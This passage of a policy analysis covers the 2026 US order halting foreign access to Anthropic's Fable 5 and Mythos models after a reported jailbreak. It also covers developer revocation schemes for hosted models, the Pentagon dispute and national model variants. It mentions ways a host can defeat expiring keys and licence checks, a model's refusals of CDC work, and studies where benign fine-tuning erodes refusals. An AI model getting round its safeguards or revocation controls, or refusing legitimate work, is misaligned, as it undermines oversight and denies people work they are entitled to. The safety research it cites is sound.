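Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions behind the order. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a particular company that it needs a licence because an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The bureau does this in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation.

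The department had used such letters against sales of advanced chips to China. Applying one to the use of a model was new, and it departed from the bureau's long-standing position on remote use of software. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things the government might control: the weights, dangerous outputs and any access at all. Weights fit export law best, but they stay on the developer's servers when people use a model over the internet, so controlling them would not have stopped foreign customers. To stop those customers, the department had to treat access itself as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to give the bureau authority over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers.

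Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House also questioned the order, asking whether other models had the same capability and what criteria Anthropic would have to meet to regain access (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that it does not need the sign-off of the State, Defense and Energy departments to issue such orders by letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

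Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, which draws on a copy of the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable 5 work as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

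Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later tested older and weaker models on the same material and found that many could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a large commercial interest in the result, but more than 80 security executives and experts supported its position. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre judged the safeguards extraordinarily strong before and after the changes that followed. Kessler told the committee that the order was based on the government's evaluation of the risks.

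In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an unnamed official said the model had to stay locked down until the US government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. If that was the aim, the order was meant partly to give the United States a head start, which matters to allied governments because they had the same kinds of systems to defend.

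### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list includes more than 100 American institutions. Before the order, Anthropic had let 200 institutions in 15 countries use an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to look for vulnerabilities, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026). Foreign institutions that wanted Mythos 5 had to keep waiting. The letter did not mention Fable 5, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

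The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google and Microsoft "as quickly as possible". Customers who used those clouds to keep their requests in Europe or Asia may therefore have waited longer than customers who accepted processing in the United States.

Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often, and Anthropic redirected these to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company promised the US government expanded early access to future models, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks and computing power for its tests. Users abroad had to accept a stricter product on terms their governments had not helped negotiate.

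### Reactions abroad

The order came three days before G7 leaders met in Evian, France. The other six members were "quite annoyed and upset", Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026). President Emmanuel Macron welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026). He urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself and promised more money for French developers. In the meantime, he looked for a way round the order, discussing access through "trusted partners" with the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

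In *Dependence Day* (2026), a note published on 15 June, the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, described the kill switch as "no longer a hypothesis" and called for European computing power, talent and frontier research. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). Nolan (2026) collected other responses in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing capacity with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

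Firms that had built the models into their work had to stop mid-task, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The damage was probably modest, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and the older Claude models still worked. According to *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), an explainer from the French broadcaster franceinfo, the immediate consequences were limited and the greater worry was about the future.

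Most of these politicians asked for European models or guaranteed access, not for American models on European machines. Analysts have argued more for hosting. Woodward and Rogoyski want states to control inference, with either open-weight or licensed models, specifically to guard against revocation. They estimate the cost at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The events of June allow a rough test of their advice for a licensed closed model.

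### Which local copies would have kept working

Anthropic had to comply with the order wherever the servers were. On the evening of 12 June, AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). The table applies a similar order to each form of deployment, assuming the site already holds the model.

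| Deployment | Likely effect | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Local data storage, inference abroad | Stops the same day | The model was never in the country |
| Foreign company's own region | Stops the same day | The developer or cloud company can disable the model remotely |
| Separate European cloud owned by an American company | Probably stops the same day | The parent company is subject to American orders |
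| National campus where an American company runs the models | Stops the same day | The operator obeys the order, whoever owns the building |
| Local partner's sovereign cloud | May keep running | Whether the partner holds the key, and whether it is willing to defy the developer |
| Disconnected installation | Keeps running | No outside signal can reach the machines |

Rules on staff would not have helped, because most of the EU residents who run AWS's European Sovereign Cloud would count as foreign nationals under an order like Lutnick's. The cloud companies have promised to contest suspension orders, but a challenge would have come too late, since a court case takes weeks at best and Anthropic switched the models off in less than five hours. In any case, the order went to the developer, which had made no such promise to European customers.

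A local partner, such as a German company that already had the weights and the key when the order arrived, could argue that serving a German ministry from a German building was not an export, a re-export or a transfer to anyone new, and that Lutnick had written to Anthropic, not to it. But the department had just broadened the meaning of "export" to cover ordinary access, and a company that needs American chips and software updates might not want to test the argument. Even if the argument was sound, the company's contract with the developer may require it to follow American export law.

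Only a disconnected site could have been confident of continuing, but it almost certainly would not have had Fable 5. The order came three days after the model's release, and ministries take much longer than that to test and install a model. Even connected sites can lag behind new releases, as OpenAI's older models in the UAE show. For Fable 5, Anthropic also required customers' data to be retained for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks, and a disconnected site could not have supplied those data.

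The disconnected ministry would have had an older model that worked throughout June. Older Claude models also kept working over the internet, because the order did not cover them, so even the most independent form of local hosting would have gained the ministry nothing on this occasion. The order would also have stopped any government from importing the weights of Fable 5 without a licence, so a state that waited for a crisis before asking for a copy would have been too late.

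Possible future orders make a stronger case for hosting than the orders made so far. If the United States sanctioned a whole ministry, as it sanctioned Khan, or blocked every model from one developer, older models would become unavailable too. A copy that needed no permission from abroad would then be valuable, especially for work that doesn't need the newest model, such as summarising letters to the tax office. It would be less useful for cyber defence, because an agency looking for flaws in its own networks wants a model at least as good as the attackers', and an installed copy falls behind once updates stop.

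### Whether it could happen again

One objection is that governments are planning around an event that lasted under three weeks and is unlikely to recur. American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Macron warned that the companies could lose value if access went on and off like a light switch, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were already looking for less erratic suppliers. Rozenshtein observed at the time that the US government also wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. On this view, the ban was short because it threatened American commercial interests, and the same threat would deter another.

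Lost revenue deters companies much more than it deters officials. Anthropic disagreed with the order, was preparing to sell shares to the public and had strong commercial reasons to keep the models running, yet it complied the same evening. Woodward and Rogoyski also conclude that a legal order can override commercial preference. Officials may still consider the cost to the industry, and probably did in June, but a host state cannot rely on them to do so in a crisis it cares about.

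The order also ended partly because Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans, so American firms lost the models too and had reason to complain. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could cut off only foreigners, with much less domestic pressure to lift it.

The US government can still act again. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they avoid the review process set out in an executive order of 2 June. That process lets officials examine a new model for up to 30 days before release. It is formally voluntary, but HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes it as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

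A repeat is therefore more likely to be a delay than a sudden shutdown. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of government-approved partners and called the arrangement a short-term step. By late 2026 its European customers could use even newer models, so the wait did not last. But in-country hosting cannot protect a foreign government from such a delay, because there is no copy to host until the home state allows the model's release abroad.

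### The comparison with GPS

For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its GPS navigation satellites less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo, Russia revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They conclude that when the whole world depends on something one state controls, even its friends build their own, because no assurance is ever fully credible. They think the problem is worse for AI, since private firms with duties to shareholders and creditors stand between the two governments.

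The comparison with Galileo supports hosting less than its advocates might like. Europe designed and launched Galileo's satellites and can replace them. Washington cannot switch off a hosted copy of an American model, but the host state cannot update it.

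## The developer's wish to revoke a hosted model

A copy that keeps running through a dispute also keeps running when its developer has good reason to stop it. Revocation means withdrawing a model from a site that holds it. A developer that serves a model over the internet can withdraw it at any time. If the model runs on a host's own machines, the developer needs either the host's cooperation or some control that the host would rather not grant.

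### Reasons to withdraw a model

Testers sometimes find a dangerous ability, or a way around the safeguards, only after a model is released. When that happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic added a new filter to the copies it served. A disconnected site would have kept the old safeguards until someone physically brought in the filter.

The host may also misuse the model. A government could license it for tax letters and then let the police use it to track dissidents. Developers do cut off customers they distrust. Anthropic, for example, reports giving up several hundred million dollars in revenue to end the use of Claude by firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

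If the developer suspects that someone has stolen the weights, closing the site keeps later versions from the same thief, though it will not recover what was taken. A change in law, such as a new sanction, can force a developer to drop a customer it wants to keep. Developers also retire old versions because each one needs engineers, security patches and guarded storage, but a ministry may have only just approved the version its supplier wants to retire.

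The host's attitude to revocation depends on the developer's reason for it. The host will usually want a dangerous flaw fixed, and will often accept a model's retirement in exchange for a newer one. It will resist a withdrawal meant to punish its conduct or enforce a foreign order. If its own intelligence service took the weights, it may obstruct the developer at every step.

### Means of revocation

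A developer can encrypt the weights and issue a key that expires after, say, 30 days. If the site is connected, the developer can stop the model by not issuing the next key. A disconnected site has to rely on a local clock to tell when the key has expired, and the host can set that clock back. A sealed chip with its own clock would make this harder, but the host would have years to attack the chip. Weights already in memory also stay readable after the key expires, until the machines restart or the software erases them.

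A licence that needs renewal is a signed file that the software checks before it runs the model. A courier can bring renewals to a disconnected site on a drive. But if the weights are readable, a programmer can delete the check or load the weights into different software. The developer might detect this in the logs of a connected site, but a disconnected site's operator could do it undetected.

A developer that refuses to supply updates puts pressure on the host only gradually. A disconnected site can go without updates for longer because outsiders cannot easily reach its unpatched flaws.

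Contractual erasure rests on the host's certificate, though at a connected site the developer can at least see the model stop answering.

All four methods can end service to a customer who has never had readable weights, but none can recover weights that a thief has taken or a host has secretly kept. An expired key does not stop someone who copied the file after decryption, and a court order to erase the weights works only on people the court can find and compel. Developers can therefore promise to be able to stop serving a model, but not to recover its weights.

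### Why one deployment cannot fully serve both sides

The conflict between host and developer can be put as a short argument:

1. A host is safe from remote cutoff only if no outsider can stop the model.
2. A developer can revoke the model only if some outsider can stop it.
3. So no single deployment can make the host fully safe from cutoff and also let the developer revoke.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Premise 1 is strict, since a host might accept an outsider who could stop the model but has no motive to. That host considers the risk small but is not fully safe. Premise 2 does not hold when the host itself wants the model removed, because then no outsider needs power over it. This exception covers most safeguard failures and retirements but very little misuse, which is where the developer most needs to revoke the model.

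### Whether Anthropic could switch off Claude at the Pentagon

The best public evidence on both premises comes from a dispute inside the United States. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that Anthropic supplied through partners' platforms. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits.

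On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, a label that lets his department exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official quoted in *Anthropic and the DoW*, wrote that the Department of War "can't trust a system a private company can switch off at any moment". Many European officials would say the same of any American developer.

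The government told a court in March that Anthropic might disable Claude or pre-emptively change its behaviour before or during military operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Anthropic answered in its April *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that once Claude runs in the Pentagon's classified environments, the company has "no technical means to disable, alter, or influence it". Anthropic also said it cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model and can influence Claude only before the Pentagon puts it into service.

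The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this account in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). According to the order, nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a deployed model. It also cannot update Claude like ordinary software. To change the model, it has to train a replacement, which the department and the cloud companies test before approving. Claude Gov includes software that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the software cannot block anything. Anthropic supplied this evidence itself, but the government, which had a strong incentive to rebut it, instead retreated from its claim that the company had a back door.

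The finding covers only Anthropic. A cloud company or contractor that runs the platform could presumably still shut it down. A foreign ministry that wanted the same protection would therefore also need an operator that the US government cannot command.

Anthropic could not enforce its own terms because it had no access to these systems. The court called the limits on military use purely contractual and found that the company had no direct view of what the department did with Claude. If officials had used the model for mass surveillance, Anthropic might never have known. The case therefore supports premise 2. It also undermines the argument in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) that governments should prefer open-weight models because no supplier can withdraw them. Claude is a closed model, and Anthropic could not withdraw it from these systems either, because of where it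 ran and who controlled the machines.

### A host's remaining doubts

The dispute continued after proof that Anthropic had no switch. The California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On 25 September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, which Hegseth had made under a different statute. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains that the majority read "deny" in the statute as simply declining to allow something, so the department did not have to show hostile intent. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, objected that this would make a supplier a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce contract terms that the department considers unreasonable. Morse (2026),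 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges at the May hearing suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the supplier might be enough to justify the label. On trust, Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have accepted the department's terms quietly. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects that a supplier creates uncertainty whenever it reserves control over lawful military uses.

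Part of this worry is reasonable even without a switch, because a model can refuse work that its developer trained it to refuse. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic and its partners then arranged for the agency to use the model in a way that suited its work. The court found no sign of malice. A disconnected ministry with the same problem would have to wait for a new model, so it needs to test a model for refusals before installing it.

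### Time limits and notice periods

Some compromises give the host time to find a replacement. An expiring licence does this automatically. If each licence lasts L days from delivery and a new one arrives every R days, a host whose renewals stop without warning can keep running the model for between L − R and L more days.

With a 90-day licence renewed every 30 days, the host could keep running the model for 60 to 90 days after renewals stopped. That would have been more than enough in June, when the American controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. But if the developer stopped renewals because of a dangerous flaw, the flawed model would also keep running for at least 60 days. With a 7-day licence renewed daily, the developer could stop the model within a week, but the host would have lost it well before the June controls ended. No choice of licence length and renewal interval solves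 the problem, because each extra day the host can keep running the model is another day the developer must wait for it to stop. This assumes that the host cannot defeat the licence check.

A notice period gives the host time by relying on the developer's promise rather than a timer. The Pentagon case suggests how much time a large customer needs. Several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days of Trump's order, while the Department of War gave its own units 180 days to remove it. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who relied on the old model takes much longer.

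Six months' notice would therefore suit the retirement of an old version, but it is far too long for a dangerous flaw. The developer could break its promise by claiming an emergency, and the home state could forbid it to keep the promise through a legal order like the one in June. A host that means to keep the model could use the six months to copy the weights.

### Who decides

The parties could limit revocation to listed causes, such as theft, proven misuse or a serious safeguard failure. This would stop a developer from using withdrawal as a bargaining tool, but somebody would still have to decide whether a cause had arisen. In June, Anthropic and American officials could not agree on whether the Fable 5 jailbreak was serious. Lewin complained partly that Anthropic's terms "can change and are subject to interpretation". A developer could interpret a listed cause too broadly, and a host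 could hide misuse at a site that no outsider can inspect. An arbitrator could settle honest disagreements, but probably not within hours.

A rule requiring both parties' consent can apply either to shutting the model down or to keeping it running. If shutdown requires both to agree, the developer can't revoke the model over the host's objection, and the host could withhold consent even after misusing the model. If continued operation requires both to agree, the developer could withdraw its consent, perhaps on its government's orders, so the host has no more protection than it had without the rule.

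A neutral key holder is a more promising idea. Suppose the model needs a monthly renewal signed by any two of three parties: the host, the developer and, for example, a Swiss foundation. The host will always sign, so if the developer refuses, the foundation decides whether the model keeps running. If the foundation also refuses, the model stops when the current renewal runs out. This arrangement is fairer than most because neither the host nor the developer can settle a dispute alone.

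This arrangement still satisfies neither premise fully, because an outsider can stop the model and the developer cannot be sure the outsider will do so. The foundation could break the agreement if the United States threatened sanctions or the host offered money. In a war, it might be unable to deliver the renewal. The host might also break into the system and run the model without anyone's signature.

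States can also override private arrangements by law. Before the designation, Hegseth warned that the government might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without its restrictions. A host state could pass a similar law and apply it to the company that runs the model on its territory. The neutral party could still vote, but it would have no way to enforce its decision.

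### Software in escrow and Microsoft's promises

Escrow means depositing software with a third party, which releases it to the customer if the supplier can no longer provide the service. The best-known promise of this kind came from Microsoft in April 2025, as part of a set of commitments to Europe. The company said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court ever required it to suspend services. It also promised to "promptly and vigorously contest" any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary. It said it would write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission, making it binding on Microsoft and all its subsidiaries.

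Microsoft (2026) said that all relevant government contracts included the resilience commitments by February 2026. It still wrote that it "will store" the code in Switzerland, so it is unclear whether the repository existed by then.

The promise is a serious one for ordinary cloud services, but it does much less for a hosted frontier model. Both documents mention code but not model weights. With the code alone, a partner might restore email and databases, but it would need another model to replace the OpenAI models behind Copilot. Adding those weights to the repository would put another copy in a new trust domain, and Microsoft would presumably need OpenAI's permission.

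The trigger is also narrow, because Microsoft tied the partners' rights to a court requirement. The June order was a letter from a government department, and it took effect at once. Microsoft could challenge such a letter in court, but its partners might not be entitled to use the code during the case.

An escrow could still fail in several ways. The supplier's home state could forbid it from letting foreigners use the deposit, or the supplier could let the deposit go out of date. Switzerland could come under pressure to block the release. The partners might also fail even if they kept every promise. Microsoft expected to have more than 200 data centres in Europe, and few companies have the staff to take over even a fraction of them.

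Other cloud companies have done more in advance to keep their services running. Whyman reports that Amazon planned a replica of the source code inside the EU for its European Sovereign Cloud. Google's disconnected system goes further, because local partners can keep operating it without access to Google's global cloud. Nobody has to release anything during a crisis, but the developer has little power to revoke a model installed on that system.

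### A guaranteed older version

A developer could give a host permanent use of an older model on disconnected machines and offer the newest one only through a connected service. The host would keep a working model whatever happened abroad, and the developer could withdraw the newest one within minutes. This does not refute the argument, because each side gets what it wants in only one of the two deployments, but it is probably the best bargain available for most governments. Routine work can run on the older model, and a thief who took a year-old closed model would gain little beyond what is already free to download.

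The developer has to accept that it may never get the older model back, even if someone later finds a dangerous use for it. It should therefore choose a version whose abilities testers and users have had time to explore. The host could break the agreement by misusing the model or passing it on, and the developer could break it by supplying a model too weak to be useful or by failing to replace it every year or so as promised. The home state could block the next replacement, though the host would already have the previous one.

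The arrangement suits cyber defence least, because the newest model, which that work needs, is the one that remains revocable.

### Treaty promises

Any compromise that leaves the developer some control is vulnerable because the home state can order the developer to break its word. Only the home state can promise not to do this, and it could agree by treaty not to interrupt models that serve an ally's hospitals or courts, or to consult the ally before doing so. Whyman recommends faster negotiations between governments on economic sanctions and control over data, because worries about these drive much of the demand for sovereign clouds. The treaty that protects Estonia's data in Luxembourg is a precedent for legal immunity, but it protects the data from the state where the machines are, not from a supplier's government.

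A treaty would discourage the home state from ordering a cutoff but could not prevent one. The home state could leave the treaty or argue that a national security exception applies, and the developer would probably obey its own government while the dispute continued. The host could also break the treaty by using a protected hospital model for military work. If it did so at a disconnected site, the home state might find out only through its own spies.

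## National variants of frontier models

A national variant is a version of a model adapted to one country's language, law or norms. Even after a government has settled where a foreign model runs and who can stop it, it may want a variant that writes good Estonian, follows Emirati law or handles classified files without refusing. Some variants are an unchanged model with a page of instructions attached, while others are complete new sets of weights. Two governments that ask for "our own ChatGPT" can therefore leave the developer with very different amounts of secret material to guard.

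### Five ways to localise a model

If the Polish tax office wants a model that answers taxpayers' letters in correct official Polish, the simplest method is to put instructions before every request, such as "write formal Polish and cite the tax code". The operator can rewrite these instructions in a minute, but a determined user can sometimes get the model to ignore them, and they cannot make the model fluent in a language it can barely use.

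With retrieval, software searches the tax office's own documents for relevant passages and adds them to the request. The model can then quote a rule that parliament passed last week. The tax office, rather than the developer, may keep this collection confidential.

An adapter is a small set of extra weights used alongside the model's original ones. Full fine-tuning instead adjusts the original weights, using examples such as letters paired with good replies. Further training on national data also adjusts the original weights, but it uses far more text, such as newspapers, books and laws, so that the model learns the language as well as a style of answering.

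| Method | New material to guard | Whole new copy of the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A few pages of text | No |
| Retrieval | A collection of local documents | No |
| Adapter | A small secret file | No, unless engineers merge it into the model |
| Full fine-tuning | A complete set of weights | Yes |
| Further training on national data | A complete set of weights | Yes |

Operators often combine methods. According to Microsoft, the Korean company SK Telecom used both retrieval and models fine-tuned for Korean, and its engineers had to fix repeated text and incomplete answers.

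A country can adapt the safety filter around a model without changing the model itself. *TWGuard* (2026) describes a filter fine-tuned for Taiwan. On a general test of toxic conversations, it scored 0.645 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.538 for the original filter, so the local training had not made it worse at ordinary moderation. This arrangement appeals to developers because the government gets a component it can inspect and change, and no new version of the secret weights is created. However, a filter can only block answers, so it cannot improve the model's command of a language such as Polish.

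### What an adapter adds

Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Take a matrix W with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, which holds about 67 million numbers. Training an adapter leaves W as it is and produces two thin matrices: B, with 8,192 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 8,192 columns. During inference the chips use

W′ = W + B·A

The adapter's rank is 16, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. B and A together hold 2 × 16 × 8,192 = 262,144 numbers, 0.39 percent as many as the original.

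If every matrix in a model as large as Kimi K3 had this shape and its own adapter, the adapters would together hold about 11 billion numbers and take up 22 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A 100-megabit-per-second connection could transfer them in half an hour, compared with about 35 hours for the model. In practice, the file would usually be smaller because engineers tend to adapt only some of the matrices.

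An adapter contains only changes to the base model's weights, so a thief who steals it alone cannot run the model. The file might still reveal something about the documents used to train it, so the state has its own reason to protect it. Adapters also reduce the hardware needed, since one loaded replica can switch between several of them to serve several ministries. Permanently adding B·A to W makes the model simpler to run, but it removes these advantages because the merged file is a complete model.

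A fully fine-tuned variant is another complete copy to guard, test and update, and it would be about as useful to a thief as the original. In the earlier example of ten countries with two sites each, storing each country's variant beside the standard model at both sites would add 20 copies. If the variants replaced the standard model, the number of copies would stay the same, but the developer would have to maintain ten different models instead of one.

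If a local-processing rule covers the tax letters used as training examples, the developer has to do the training in Poland. Training even a small adapter requires the base model, so a country that had relied on a model hosted abroad would need a local copy of the weights before it could make its variant.

### OpenAI's limits on localisation

When OpenAI launched its programme of national partnerships in May 2025, it promised "AI of, by and for the needs of each particular country". One of the big open questions, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025), was how far the company would customise ChatGPT.

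OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) describes how the company offers localised systems built on one global model and sets limits through its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. Some limits apply to every deployment. For example, OpenAI will not let its models enable persecution or mass surveillance, or be used for targeted manipulation or for undermining participation in civic life.

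OpenAI has made other commitments about products it provides directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. Localisation of these products may affect language and tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify anything added. It is unclear whether these consumer commitments cover a version that a government runs for its own staff.

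OpenAI's first example is a pilot for students in Estonia that uses local curricula and teaching methods. Instructions and retrieval could achieve much of this without changing the model's weights, and OpenAI does not disclose whether it changed them.

### The version for the UAE

On the same day, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a more ambitious project, a ChatGPT for the UAE's government that would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. The global version would remain available in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law blocks an answer.

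This variant would involve new weights. According to Albergotti, OpenAI "adds new layers" for local markets through post-training (further tuning of a finished model) rather than retraining its models, which would cost too much. "New layers" sounds like an adapter, but the phrase is too vague to rule out a modified copy of the whole model.

It is also unclear whether the version is in use. In November 2026 Abu Dhabi signed four agreements with OpenAI, covering government services, energy, investment and education (Free Press Journal, *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*, 2026). A senior official said the partnership began early that year (Essaid, *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, 2026). That timing fits the February story, but a partnership on government services could just as well use the standard model.

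### Korean and American government variants

The clearest case of a closed model with altered weights comes from South Korea. In 2024 the telecoms company KT began training OpenAI's GPT-4o on Korean textbooks, encyclopedias, news articles and literature, according to The Korea Times (2024). KT worked with Microsoft and launched the resulting model, SOTA K, on 29 September 2025. Asia Business Daily's *KT and MS Launch 'SOTA K', an AI Model Tailored for Korea* reports KT's reason, that existing models rely heavily on English data and miss Korea's social and cultural context. The companies' descriptions do not make clear whether the training produced an adapter or a complete new set of weights.

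Governments may also want a variant for their own officials. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes a "custom set" of models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at languages important to intelligence work. In Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), Anthropic's head of public sector called them "custom-built". These descriptions don't prove that Anthropic changed the weights, since instructions can also make a model refuse less. But the California court found that Anthropic has to train a replacement to change the model, so altered weights are likely.

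| Variant | Known method | New weights? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for Estonian students | Local curricula and teaching methods | Not disclosed |
| ChatGPT for the UAE's government | Post-training | Yes, if OpenAI completes it as described |
| KT's SOTA K | Training GPT-4o on Korean text | Yes |
| Claude Gov | "Custom-built"; details not disclosed | Probably |

For the three that probably have new weights, outsiders cannot tell from these descriptions how large the extra file is.

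### How harmless training weakens safeguards

Training a model on harmless material can make it more likely to help with crimes. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models for *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model obeyed rose by at least 10 percentage points. In one of the paper's examples, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refuses when asked how to rob a bank, but begins to lay out a plan after a short round of training on 1,600 everyday instructions and answers, none of them about crime.

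Fine-tuning on general instructions weakened refusals in most versions, while fine-tuning on school maths problems or medical questions mostly did not. The original Llama complied with 0.7 percent of harmful requests. With rank-16 adapters trained on instructions, which are small files, it complied with between 34 and 59 percent, and after full fine-tuning with between 53.5 and 84.4 percent.

Cao and colleagues also trained a simple detector to tell harmful requests from harmless ones by reading the original model's internal numbers, then applied it unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the detector still separated the two almost perfectly in every version. Just before the answer began, however, the internal numbers for harmful requests had become more like those for harmless ones, and this shift was largest in the versions that had lost most of their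 refusals. This suggests that the fine-tuned models could still recognise harmful requests but that something between recognising and refusing them had weakened, which gives some hope of repair.

Adapting a model to a national language can also affect its safety. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (Hawkins, Rawal et al., 2026) translated 1,000 harmless training examples into eight languages and tested 357 small models on harmful requests. After training in Portuguese, Google's Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. In English tests, the same model generally became more cautious after training in a foreign language. A developer that tested only in English could have concluded that localising the model had made it safer.

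The effect varies. Most versions of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, complied with fewer harmful requests after training, possibly because their general quality had fallen. General-knowledge test scores did not reliably show whether safety had changed, so a variant that performs its task well may still have lost some safeguards.

Safety can also decline in a language that was absent from the training data. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) trained a small multilingual model on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, then gave it 291 harmful requests in several languages. An automatic checker flagged 5.2 percent of the original model's Korean answers and 17.9 percent of the new model's, with no detected change in English. The Korean figure rose by about as much when the training data contained no Korean. The refusal rate in Swahili, also absent from the training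 data, fell by 9.3 percentage points.

The checker's figure was too high, though. Three native Korean readers, who did not know which model had written each answer, also found a rise, but one about 40 to 75 percent as large. The checker also flagged more of the new model's answers to harmless questions, so a change of style probably accounts for part of its figure.

Further training on national data has produced similar results. In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to bypass the safeguards of several models, 750 times each. They succeeded in 15.6 percent of attempts against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and two to three times as often against its Thai and Nordic versions.

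All these experiments used open-weight models much smaller than frontier models, the largest having 32 billion parameters. Hawkins and colleagues saw smaller changes in their larger models, and closed models usually have filters around them as well, so the percentages probably do not apply to a national version of ChatGPT or Claude. Still, nobody can assume that a variant keeps the safeguards of its base model, especially at a disconnected site where the developer cannot monitor it.

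### Testing and repairing each variant

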